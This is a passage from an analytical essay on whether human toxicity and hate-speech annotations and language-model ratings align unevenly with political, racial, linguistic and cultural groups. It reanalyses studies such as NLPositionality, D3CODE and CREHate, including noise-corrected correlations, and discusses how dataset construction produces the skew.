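If beliefs shape toxicity ratings, a model could match one political group better than another. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) tests this with 3,750 YouTube comments on news about LGBTQ+ people. One Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labeled each comment as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant to LGBTQ+ people. The labels measure sentiment rather than toxicity, but the design has the advantage of giving each group exactly one rating per comment.

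| Model | Matches with Democrats | Matches with Independents | Matches with Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 58.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 52.6% | 49.5% |

All three models matched Republicans least often, three or four percentage points less than they matched Democrats. The gap was larger for positive comments about LGBTQ+ people than for negative ones, which are closer to toxicity. On positive comments, GPT-4o mini's F1 score was 0.72 with Democrats and 0.65 with Republicans, while on negative comments the scores were 0.65 and 0.62.

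Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other less than LGBTQ+ raters and others did (Cohen's kappa of 0.41 versus 0.45), which is some evidence that politics matters more than identity. But the difference is small, and *Hope vs. Hate* doesn't test whether it could be due to chance.

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) found no clear political lean in classifiers. They agreed about equally with Democrats, Republicans and Independents on which comments were offensive, and slightly more with Republicans on which weren't. Republicans were more likely to object to swearing, marking 94% of comments containing "fuck" as offensive, compared with 88% for Democrats. This fits Sap and colleagues' finding that conservatives rate vulgar posts as more offensive.

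Conservatives aren't always more tolerant of hateful content. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election, and the more conservative raters applied the hate speech label slightly more often (a rank correlation of about 0.14). The study's definition of hate speech included false statements that damage someone's reputation, so raters may have been defending politicians they liked. With only 34 raters, six of them conservative, a few individuals could have produced the result. The study also compared six language models with the raters' majority vote, but not with each political group.

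A model's political lean therefore probably depends on the topic. A model might match liberals on anti-Black posts but conservatives on swearing, and a single score for political alignment would hide this difference.

### Beliefs differ between groups too

Defenders of the first position can reply that beliefs differ between groups, so identity can affect ratings through belief. In the 15-post study, racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservatism, −0.19 with being Black and −0.13 with being a woman. Support for free offensive speech was also higher among conservatives, men and White people.

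These correlations allow a rough check of how much of each group difference could come from racist beliefs. If race affected the offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts only through racist beliefs, the expected correlation between race and the ratings would be −0.19 × −0.51, or about 0.10.

| Characteristic | Expected if it worked only through racist beliefs | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Black instead of White | 0.10 | 0.10 |
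| Conservative politics | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Woman instead of man | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Racist beliefs could therefore account for nearly all of the differences by race and politics, but less than half of the difference by gender. This calculation assumes that beliefs shape ratings rather than the reverse. Also, with 641 raters, a correlation of 0.10 could easily be off by 0.08. Still, the result suggests that the first and third positions are partly compatible. Black and White people may rate anti-Black posts differently on average because their beliefs about racism differ on average.

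However, race is a poor proxy for belief when choosing raters, because a correlation of −0.19 means that most of the variation in racist beliefs is within racial groups. Political leaning is a much better proxy. A team that balances its raters by race but recruits mostly liberals, or mostly conservatives, could still get skewed labels for anti-Black posts.

Sap and colleagues' data may also understate how much race usually matters. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that raters' ethnicity helped explain polarized ratings in every dataset they tested except this one. A likely reason is that the 571-post study assigned each post to two White conservatives and two White liberals, so much of the disagreement would be among White raters.

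## Whether the gaps between groups come from uneven sample sizes

Santy and colleagues ranked groups of very different sizes by correlation. People from English-speaking countries gave 4,025 ratings of the hate speech posts, and people from Latin America gave 65. An average of one or two ratings depends heavily on who happened to rate the post, and this noise lowers its correlation with any set of labels. Part of the ranking could therefore reflect how many people from each group took part rather than what they think.

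### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose each rating is the sum of the group's shared view of a post and the rater's personal deviation from that view. If Krippendorff's alpha is 0.40, about 40% of the variation in single ratings comes from the shared view and 60% from the deviations. Averaging n ratings keeps the shared part as it is and divides the variance of the deviations by n. The shared view's portion of the variation in the averages is called their reliability:

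reliability = α / (α + (1 − α)/n) = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

The deviations have nothing to do with the dataset's labels. They make the averages vary more without making them vary together with the labels, so

observed r = true r × √reliability

Here, the true r is the correlation the group would have if enough of its members rated each post for their deviations to cancel out.

The first equation is the Spearman–Brown formula. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) had two separate sets of crowd workers rate how similar the words in 353 pairs are. Single ratings from the two sets agreed with an alpha of 0.574, and averages of 13 ratings agreed with an alpha of 0.940, close to the 0.946 the formula predicts. But Wong and Paritosh note that the formula holds for intraclass correlation, a related measure of agreement, and they know of no equivalent for alpha. Applying it to alpha is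 therefore an approximation, which may work less well for three answer options than for a ten-point scale.

### The Dynahate correlations without the noise

The English-speaking group gave 4,025 ratings to 300 posts, an average of 13.4 per post. With an alpha of 0.40, that many ratings per post gives a reliability of 0.90, so the reported correlation of 0.70 implies a true correlation of 0.74.

The Latin American group's alpha is only 0.20. If the group had the same true r and its 65 ratings were all of different posts, the reliability would also be 0.20 and the expected correlation would be 0.33. Santy and colleagues don't report how many posts each group rated, but we can estimate from a correlation and its p-value that the Latin American raters covered about 38 posts, with 1.7 ratings each. That raises the expected correlation to 0.40. The reported correlation is 0.39, so noise could account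 for the entire gap between the two groups.

The next table repeats the calculation for other groups. Its last two columns are calculated from published figures and are not results of the study. Neither Santy and colleagues nor Alipour and colleagues, who reused the ratings, made this correction, and nobody else seems to have published one. The final column estimates what each correlation would be if the group had given exactly one rating per post.

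| Group | Ratings per post (estimate) | Alpha | Reliability | Reported r | r without noise | r with one rating per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 13.4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Protestant Europe | 3.0 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Confucian countries | 2.3 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| African-Islamic countries | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
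| Latin America | 1.7 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Native English speakers | 12.1 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Other native languages | 4.9 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| White | 6.1 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Asian | 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Black | 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Latino | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
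| Men | 6.2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Women | 7.9 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Non-binary people | 1.7 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Ages 20–30 | 7.3 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Ages 30–40 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

White raters' lead over Black raters disappears. Corrected for noise, the correlation with Dynahate is 0.76 for White raters and 0.82 for Black raters, and with one rating per post, the two groups' correlations are practically equal. The higher corrected correlation for Black raters isn't good evidence that Dynahate matches them better. Even if their alpha of 0.34 were exact, the 95% confidence interval for their corrected correlation would run from about 0.66 to 0.96. If their alpha were 0.44, like White raters', the corrected correlation would be 0.74.

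After the correction, the lower correlation for non-binary people also disappears for Dynahate. For the classifier Rewire, the gap shrinks but remains, with correlations of 0.47 for non-binary people, 0.63 for men and 0.58 for women. The correlation for people in their thirties is about the same as for people in their twenties, at 0.70 against 0.72, but still below that for people in their forties, which rises from 0.63 to nearly 1. A shortage of ratings therefore doesn't explain the dip in the thirties.

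The gap between native and non-native English speakers is more robust. It shrinks from 0.24 to 0.17, which is still about twice its standard error if the alphas are exact. Protestant Europe also stays well below the English-speaking countries, at 0.50 compared with 0.74, although its members agreed with one another almost as much. A shortage of ratings therefore doesn't fully explain either gap.

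The last two columns measure different things. Removing the noise shows how well the labels match a group's shared view, even if its members disagree a lot. Equalizing the number of ratings keeps the effect of that disagreement, so groups with a low alpha still get low correlations. That's why the Latin American group is level with the English-speaking group when the noise is removed but well behind it when the number of ratings is equalized. If Latin American raters misread English posts more often, removing the noise would also remove the effect of those errors.

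The method fails for people with professional degrees. They gave about 1.5 ratings per post with an alpha of 0.09, which turns their reported correlation of 0.61 into 1.67, above the maximum possible value of 1. Under the formula, their alpha would have to be at least 0.28 to keep the correlation within that limit, so the published value is probably far too low by chance. A small group's alpha is based on the few posts that two or more of its members rated, and an error in it can badly distort the corrected correlation. The figures for one rating per post are much less sensitive to such errors.

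The correction also requires that each group rated a random selection of posts, but the study didn't ensure this. The website drew a third of each volunteer's posts from those that nobody in their demographic group had rated, and a third from those that someone in the group had already rated. It spread the rest across different types of hate. A small group could therefore have ended up with clearer or more ambiguous posts than a large one, and the formula can't correct for that.

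### Two readings of the same ratings

Brown and colleagues counted how often language models exactly matched individual ratings, instead of correlating the models' ratings with group averages, so large groups no longer benefited from averaging out their members' deviations. By this measure, the models agreed less often with White and college-educated volunteers, which looks like a reversal of the original ranking.

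The last column of the table shows the correlations with Dynahate after the same advantage is removed. In that column, White raters lead Black raters by only 0.02.

Unlike correlations, exact matches also depend on how often a group says "hate speech". Suppose a model calls 60 out of 100 posts toxic. One group calls 30 posts hateful, all of them among the model's 60. It matches the model on 70 posts, with a correlation of 0.53. Another group calls 60 posts hateful, 48 of them among the model's 60. It matches the model on 76 posts, with a correlation of 0.50. Which group appears closer to the model therefore depends on the measure used.

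The wording of the question could produce this difference. The volunteers judged whether a post was hate speech, but Brown and colleagues asked the models whether it was toxic. They chose this word to bridge the gap between the volunteers' narrow definition and the broader question GPT-4 received in the original study. Toxicity covers more than hate speech, so the models probably said yes more often than they would have if asked about hate speech, which would make them agree more with people who label many posts hateful. The models also had to answer yes or no, while volunteers could choose "not sure". The paper describes the volunteers' labels as binary and doesn't explain what happened to the "not sure" answers.

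The racial makeup also differs, with White people making up 62% in the data used by Alipour and colleagues but 28% of the raters in Brown and colleagues' data. Because the ethnicity question was optional and asked only of people in the United States, raters who named an ethnicity gave at most about 3,100 of the 5,005 ratings in the original study. Among the four largest ethnic groups, White people gave 61% of the ratings, which fits the 62%.

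Brown and colleagues, however, list 296 White raters, 766 non-White raters and only 19 with no information. So many people never saw the question that the paper almost certainly counted blank answers as non-White. It would then be comparing White Americans with everyone else, including White Europeans and Americans who skipped the question. The comparison doesn't show that models agree less with White people than with people of color.

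The education result has a similar problem. The paper's text gives 253 college-educated raters and 614 others, but its demographics table appears to have these numbers the other way round. The table puts college-educated raters in the first column for the other three datasets, and the first column for NLPositionality contains the 614. The original study also supports the table, since people with at least a college education gave more than three quarters of the ratings for which education level is known. If the regression used the same coding as the text, the direction of the education result is wrong.

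Brown and colleagues also count 1,082 raters, compared with 484 in the original hate speech experiment and 412 in Alipour and colleagues' version, and they don't explain the difference. Until someone reruns the analysis without the blank answers, the apparent reversal is weak evidence against the original ranking.

### How much of the racial gap is left

Alipour and colleagues checked whether chance could explain GPT-4o mini's lower correlations with Black raters, partly by recalculating the gaps on 1,000 random resamples of the ratings. Resampling can't remove the effect of noise on the correlations, because the smaller group is just as small in every resample. So a gap can be highly significant and still come from uneven numbers of ratings.

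The next table shows how low alpha would have to be for noise alone to produce the gaps. The calculation assumes that both groups have the same true r and the same alpha, and that their ratings are spread evenly. For the two largest datasets, it also assumes that no post had more than one Black rater.

| Dataset | r, White raters | r, Black raters | Ratings per post, White and Black | Noise explains the whole gap if alpha is at most |
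|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.72 | 4 and 2 | 0.45 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | 1.9 and 1 | 0.57 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6.1 and 1.7 | 0.10 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 6.4 and 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | 2.0 and 1 | 0.18 |

In NLPositionality and POPQUORN, agreement between raters was well above these limits, with alphas of 0.34 to 0.44 and 0.29 respectively, so noise can't explain the whole gap in either dataset. Removing it roughly halves both gaps, from 0.25 to about 0.12. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, noise could explain the whole gap only if raters hardly agreed at all.

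For the other two datasets, ordinary levels of agreement would be low enough. For instance, the Wikipedia raters' agreement was 0.45, exactly the limit for Sap and colleagues' posts and below the limit for Measuring Hate Speech. The racial gap therefore probably remains, but smaller, in three of the five datasets, and could be an artifact in the other two.

The remaining gap in NLPositionality is also only slightly larger than its standard error, so that dataset alone couldn't establish the gap. POPQUORN provides better evidence because it has far more ratings by Black people, although those ratings come from few individuals. Schäfer and colleagues also found POPQUORN's gap when they compared GPT-4o and Claude with one person at a time.

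Occhipinti and colleagues compared distributions of answers instead of averages, but this method also puts small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose a model gives each of the five answers a probability of 20%, and a group's members are divided just as evenly. With hundreds of raters per comment, the model's score for that group would be close to 1. With one rater, the score is 0.5 if that person chooses either end of the scale, 0.65 for the second or fourth answer, and 0.7 for the middle. The average score is 0.6, even though the model's probabilities exactly match how the group is divided.

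This is why the racial gaps shrank, especially for base models, when the researchers kept only one random rating per group for each text. The racial groups still ranked in the same order in all 12 instruct models, but the order of the education groups reversed in two.

In a second check, a model's answer counted as correct only if its most likely answer matched the group's most common one. The racial gaps among instruct models mostly grew, so the spread of the models' predictions can't be the cause. But this check doesn't remove the effect of unequal sample sizes, because the most common answer among six people is less random than one person's answer. The matched ratings are therefore the better test of sample size.

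The results support a real but small preference for White raters' judgments, with two reservations. The published check pools offensiveness with politeness and intimacy, and the preference was weaker on offensiveness alone even before matching. Keeping one rating per group also doesn't ensure that the groups rated the same texts. Black raters saw only about two thirds of the Reddit comments, and the paper doesn't mention limiting the comparison to texts that both groups rated.

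*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) ranks individual raters by how close they are to a model, rather than averaging each group, and calculates what share of each group falls in the closest quarter. If a group is as close to the model as the others, its expected share is 25%, whatever its size. A small group's share is more likely to be far from 25% by chance, but it can be too high as easily as too low.

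The study still found differences between groups. When models' profiles were built from three datasets and tested on a fourth, the models were consistently least aligned with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most aligned with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When the profile came from the same dataset as the raters, the closest groups varied by model. This is good evidence that uneven averages don't create all the gaps, but not that the ranking of groups is the same for every model.

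### A study that would settle it

A better study would collect the same number of ratings from each group on the same posts. For example, 200 people per group could each rate 30 posts chosen at random from a set of 300, giving 20 ratings per post from every group. Differences in internal agreement would then matter much less. If one group had an alpha of 0.40 and another 0.20, their highest possible correlations would be 0.96 and 0.91, compared with 0.63 and 0.45 if each post had only one rating per group.

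DICES-350 comes close to this design, but the same 20 or so people represent each racial group throughout, so a few unusual individuals could shift all the results. Spreading the ratings over 200 people would reduce that risk without requiring more ratings. The raters would also have to judge toxicity rather than safety in general.

The study should report a noise ceiling for each group, which is the correlation that a perfect model of the group's shared view could reach. Researchers can estimate it by repeatedly splitting the group in half at random, correlating the two halves' average ratings, and using the Spearman–Brown formula to correct for each half having fewer raters than the full group. The square root of the result is the ceiling. Dividing a model's correlation by the ceiling gives the fraction of the achievable correlation that the model reaches.

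Recent studies often don't report how much their raters agreed with one another. Kamruzzaman and colleagues, whose five models agreed only weakly with human toxicity ratings, acknowledge that they left this out and say that readers should judge the models' scores against the limit that rater disagreement imposes. Without knowing that limit, readers can't tell whether a weighted kappa of 0.28 reflects a poor model or raters who agreed little with one another.

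It would also help to measure how much the groups differ from each other before asking which one a model resembles. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) introduces a measure that could do this. It pairs ratings of the same text from two pools of raters and compares their disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. If Black and White raters agreed with each other as much as they did among themselves, a large gap in how well a model matched each group would point to a flaw in the measurement.

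With four groups, the study would need 24,000 ratings, a little over half as many as the original 123 raters gave for DICES-350.

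## Whether the judgments are Western or only English-speaking

Santy and colleagues call the skew in their results Western, but the country group that stands out is both Western and English-speaking. It includes the United States, Britain and Australia, but not India, Nigeria or South Africa, where English is also an official language. To separate the two explanations, we would need data from Western people whose first language isn't English and from English speakers outside the West.

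NLPositionality has some data of the first kind. The table shows how strongly each group's ratings correlate with the labels in Dynahate and in the companion experiment on everyday actions.

| Country lived in longest | Hate speech (Dynahate) | Everyday actions |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Confucian | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Protestant Europe | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| African-Islamic | 0.39 | 0.54 |
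| Latin America | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Baltic | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Orthodox Europe | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| West and South Asia | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Catholic Europe | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Dynahate's labels align most with judgments from the English-speaking countries and least with those from Catholic Europe. Protestant Europe is level with the African-Islamic countries. If the labels reflected a Western idea of hate speech, both European groups should rank right after the English-speaking countries. Correcting for small groups makes the pattern look even less Western, because the Confucian and Latin American groups then draw level with the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe doesn't.

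The results for everyday actions don't follow a Western pattern either. The Confucian group is almost level with the English-speaking one, and Protestant and Catholic Europe are close to West and South Asia.

### Different values or a different reading

A simpler explanation is that people who learned English later in life misread some of the posts. Santy and colleagues note that Dynahate's original raters were mostly British and native English speakers. Much of the hate is also implicit, so a Dutch volunteer who misses a sarcastic hint will mark a hateful post as harmless, even if she and the British writer have the same idea of hate speech.

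The everyday actions provide a rough check because phrases such as "telling a woman what to do" are easy to read. Native speakers' ratings correlate with the labels for these actions at 0.76 and non-native speakers' at 0.62, a gap of 0.14, compared with 0.24 for the hate speech posts. A language barrier would produce a smaller gap on easier texts. But non-native speakers gave twice as many ratings in that experiment, which would narrow the gap by itself.

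Agreement within the groups suggests that misreading isn't the whole explanation. If people misread posts in different ways, they should also disagree with one another. Agreement was indeed lower in the Confucian group (alpha of 0.24) and West and South Asia (0.21), but people from Protestant Europe (0.37) and Catholic Europe (0.41) agreed with one another about as much as people from English-speaking countries did (0.40). NLPositionality can't show whether the Europeans shared a view of hate speech that differed from the British one or all missed the same British slang.

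### Fluent readers in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) reduced the language problem in *D3CODE* by recruiting only people who said they read and write English well. The 4,309 participants came from 21 countries in eight regions, with over 500 people per region. They rated 4,554 English comments from Jigsaw's datasets on a five-point scale, where 0 means not offensive at all. At least three people from every region rated each comment, so no region's averages were noisier merely because fewer people took part.

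Participants could also answer that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) gave this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. A language barrier would normally produce the opposite pattern. This doesn't rule one out, though, because someone who misses an allusion may not notice, and people hired for their English may not like to admit that they don't understand.

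In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) found that average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest, at 0.80, in both Oceania and the Sinosphere (here China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Averages in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian cultural sphere were also higher than in North America and Western Europe. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The regional differences remained after adjusting for age, gender or social status, and giving raters a definition of extremely offensive language reduced them only somewhat.

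The Sinosphere's low ratings don't fit a simple division between the West and everyone else. They may partly reflect the 176 Chinese participants, who gave unusually low ratings and were mostly between 30 and 50. Participants from countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give lower ratings, but the relationship was significant only without China. The similarity between Western European and North American ratings is weaker evidence of a common Western standard than it appears, because 305 of the 552 Western Europeans lived in the United Kingdom.

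Participants also completed a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. Two of them, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), partly accounted for the regional differences. A person who scored one point above their country's average on the 1-to-5 Care scale rated comments 0.14 points higher. For Purity, the difference was 0.05 points.

Individual differences within countries accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 3.6% for country and region together. But moral values are only one part of those individual differences, and the gap between the Arab countries and the Sinosphere is 0.39 points, nearly three times the effect of a one-point difference in Care. So these figures don't establish that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography does, although Xu and Jurgens cite the team's work for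 that claim.

The analysis by Davani and colleagues compares the *D3CODE* raters with Perspective API, which *D3CODE* itself doesn't do. Perspective API's scores correlated best with the majority votes in Latin America and the Arab countries, and worst with those in Oceania and the Sinosphere. If the tool had a Western or English-speaking default, its scores should have correlated well with the votes from Oceania, which includes Australia and New Zealand.

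Davani and colleagues suggest that Perspective matched Oceania and the Sinosphere poorly because its scores are high and those regions' ratings are low. A difference in level can't by itself explain a lower correlation. But if a region's majority vote is "not offensive at all" for most comments, its votes vary little, and that can lower the correlation. The result is therefore better evidence against a Western default than for a Latin American or Arab one.

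### What geography adds to other traits

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tested whether culture helps predict ratings once age, gender and, where available, ethnicity are known. Their search found 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets reported both demographics and geography. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey. Adding a rater's zone improved predictions in six of the eight datasets, including D3CODE, where it accounted for about 5% of the remaining variation between raters.

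NLPositionality was one of the two exceptions, but this isn't evidence against a cultural difference in that dataset. According to Saakyan and colleagues, 97% of its raters belonged to a single zone, although people from outside the English-speaking countries gave about a fifth of the ratings in the original study. This discrepancy probably arose because the analysis used ethnicity, which the website asked about only in the United States. If so, the analysis dropped most of the raters from the other cultures it was meant to compare.

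A small average effect can still matter for particular comments. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. They then looked for texts that a majority in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe, and found 485 among D3CODE's 4,453 comments (10.9%). That group was the traditional, survival-oriented one for 289 comments and the secular, self-expression one, which includes much of the West, for 126.

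One commenter asked how many more decades the Catholic Church would need to wise up. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found the comment offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. The comment is in easy English, so the disagreement looks like a difference in values. The overall figure of 10.9% is less certain, because it includes every comment for which the pattern was more likely than not. With a stricter threshold, the share across the datasets fell to about 3%.

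### Five countries that use English

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) compared English speakers inside and outside the West. Their dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 posts, each rated as hateful or not by five people from each of Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Comparing only English speakers removes most of the language barrier, though English isn't everyone's first language in Singapore or South Africa.

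The majority votes of all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average. Britain and Australia agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

Much of this disagreement would arise between any two small groups of raters, whatever their nationality. When Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five ratings for each post, ignoring country, the groups' majority votes differed about 19% of the time. Comparing raters from different countries raises that rate by only about two percentage points on average. Between Singapore and South Africa the increase is seven points, far more than chance would explain.

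The next table shows how often the November 2023 version of GPT-4 matched each country's majority vote. The older posts come from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, whose sources are mostly American. Lee and colleagues collected the newer posts from Reddit and YouTube using terms that people in the other four countries suggested.

| Country | Recruitment site | Alpha | All posts | Older, mostly American posts | Newer posts from the other four countries |
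|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mechanical Turk | 0.46 | 80.6% | 82.1% | 78.2% |
| United Kingdom | Prolific | 0.43 | 79.7% | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| Australia | Prolific | 0.41 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| South Africa | Prolific | 0.35 | 78.0% | 80.6% | 73.8% |
| Singapore | Tictag | 0.34 | 74.7% | 75.3% | 73.5% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that GPT models match the core English-speaking countries better. GPT-4's results for Singapore fit that conclusion, but overall it matches South African labels as well as Australian ones. The recruitment sites could also have contributed to the gap between the United States and Singapore, since the raters in each country came from a site that no other country used. The gap remains on posts where all five of a country's raters agreed, so low agreement among Singaporeans doesn't fully explain it. On those posts, GPT-4 matched 95% of the American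 labels and 87% of the Singaporean ones.

South Africa's results depend on where the posts came from. On the mostly American posts, GPT-4 matched South Africans as well as it matched Britons. On the newer posts, it matched South Africans about four percentage points less often than Britons, although both groups came from Prolific. This comparison is the best sign of a Western skew in CREHate, and it suggests the skew depends on what the posts are about as well as on who judges them. But it covers only one model, and American labels were the worst match for Flan-T5, an older open model, and the second worst for GPT-3.5.

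### Whose posts fill the datasets

*From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. Of these, 29 were in English, 12 in Arabic, seven each in Spanish and German, six each in French and Turkish, five in Portuguese and three in Indonesian. The English share fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023.

For English, Arabic and Spanish, the team also used Twitter location data to find where the people who wrote the posts lived. Most of the English writers lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and far fewer lived in India, Nigeria and Pakistan than those countries' numbers of English speakers would suggest. Writers in Jordan dominated the Arabic datasets, and writers in Chile and Spain dominated the Spanish ones. The team could locate the writers of only 8% of the posts in the English datasets, so the exact shares are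 uncertain.

A single project can determine which country dominates the data in a language. Jordan leads in Arabic largely because researchers looked for users there when building the biggest Arabic dataset, and Chile's large share comes from one team's choice of Chilean search terms. These researchers chose the country deliberately, whereas the English datasets almost never mention one.

Raters may also live in different places from the people who wrote the posts, so knowing where a dataset's posts come from is not enough to tell whose judgments it contains. None of the English datasets said where both groups were from. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic ones did, and in those the two groups' origins overlapped at least somewhat. In one English dataset, 48% of the crowd workers were from Venezuela. Its posts could be mostly American while many of its judgments came from people who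 were neither in the West nor native English speakers.

### A word that only some readers know

Suppose six people rate an invented comment, "Never trust a presstitute." The last word blends "press" and "prostitute" and accuses a journalist of selling out. Three of the raters live in Delhi, and all of them mark the comment as toxic. The other three live in Leeds and have never seen the word. One guesses that it is an insult, and two mark the comment as harmless.

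All six raters together would vote four to two that the comment is toxic. If only the raters in Leeds label it, the dataset will record it as not toxic, and a classifier trained on that dataset may learn that the word is harmless. If the dataset has no Indian posts, the word won't appear in the classifier's training data. In either case, the classifier could miss the insult in comments it moderates for an Indian newspaper.

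A study of group alignment would record this as a poor match with Indian raters, but the people in Leeds don't necessarily have different values. They might well change their answers if someone explained the word. An explanation probably wouldn't change the answers of raters who disagree about a jibe at the Catholic Church, because they already understand it. Answers also depend on whether raters are asked about offensiveness or hate speech. Under most definitions, "presstitute" is offensive but not hate speech, because it targets people for their profession.

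Tonneau and colleagues point out that "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan but a racial slur in the United Kingdom, so a classifier trained on British labels could also flag harmless posts by Pakistanis. A word's offensiveness can vary even within a country. According to *AfriHate*, "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

### Judgments in other languages

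Studies in local languages avoid asking people to judge English posts. *AfriHate* has tweets in 15 African languages, including Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, labeled by native speakers. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. But in seven of the languages, including Hausa and Zulu, three people labeled all the tweets in that language. A model that matches the Hausa labels agrees with those three people but may not agree with Hausa speakers in general.

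Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, wrote short test cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts used each country's laws to choose which groups the tests cover. The Thai tests include vulnerable workers, for example, and the Vietnamese and Philippine ones include people living with HIV. Native speakers then checked 16,415 cases. A case passed only if all three raters agreed, and the team kept the 13,579 that passed.

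Language models did worst on slang and also did poorly on implicit hate and on posts that argue against hate. The paper's abstract names Tagalog as the language with the lowest accuracy, but its introduction singles out Vietnamese, so the ranking is unclear. The tests include only cases on which everyone agreed, so they measure whether a model recognizes clear hate speech, not whose judgments it matches when people disagree. The main set of tests started as translations of English templates, so it may miss kinds of hate that have no English counterpart.

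*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tests 17 language models on 5,000 Bangla texts. One test prompts a model first as a female rater and then as a male one, and counts a changed verdict as evidence of bias. A model that gave the same American verdict both times would pass, so the test can't show whether models default to Western judgments.

A model may score poorly against local labels because its judgments reflect Western standards or because it handles Hausa or Tagalog badly. Saakyan and colleagues compared two more recent models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, with raters from different cultures on English texts, which avoids this problem. But they prompted the models to imitate each cultural group, so the results don't show whose judgments the models match by default.

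Dutch and German posts would be a useful test, because current models handle both languages well and the raters would be Western without being native English speakers. If a model matched Dutch raters on Dutch posts as well as it matched Americans on comparable English ones, the low European figures in NLPositionality would probably be due to language. If the gap remained, it would be inaccurate to call the skew Western.

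## How the skew arises in the making of datasets and the training of models

A toxicity label depends on decisions about which posts to collect, whom to hire as raters, what to ask them, how to combine their answers, and what text and feedback a model learns from. Any of these decisions could bring a system closer to one group's judgments than another's. Researchers have taken measurements at most of these stages but have seldom checked how much each stage changes whose judgments the finished system matches.

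### The people who write and label the posts

*Learning from the Worst* describes Dynahate's 20 raters in unusual detail. Of these, 65% were women, 70% were White, 60% were British and 70% were native English speakers. All were under 40, and 70% had a master's or research degree.

Santy and colleagues infer that raters' backgrounds help shape a dataset's positionality, because Dynahate's raters resemble the groups that its labels match best. But they resemble them only partly. The labels match men's ratings slightly better than women's, although most of the raters were women. A quarter of the raters had a research degree, yet the labels match people with a PhD less well than people who went to college. The resemblance is clearest in language, because the gap between native and non-native speakers remains after correcting for group size.

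The figures for Social Chemistry, the dataset behind the experiment on everyday actions, also don't show that a dataset aligns best with people of its raters' age. Its raters were mostly in their thirties, but its labels correlate better with the judgments of people in their twenties (0.74) than in their thirties (0.66). Volunteers in their twenties gave over four times as many ratings as those in their thirties, which may explain the difference.

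Dynahate's raters also wrote the posts, so a label partly records what the writer meant. The project's list of priority targets includes Polish people, Travellers, Pakistanis and the working class, and one of its examples of a non-hateful post complains about the NHS, Britain's health service. Volunteers in other countries may misread posts with such references more easily.

The project found one direct sign that individual raters influenced the data. In the second round, a classifier did well when the same people had written its training and test posts, but substantially worse on posts by people whose work it hadn't seen. This drop could come from differences in writing style as well as in judgment.

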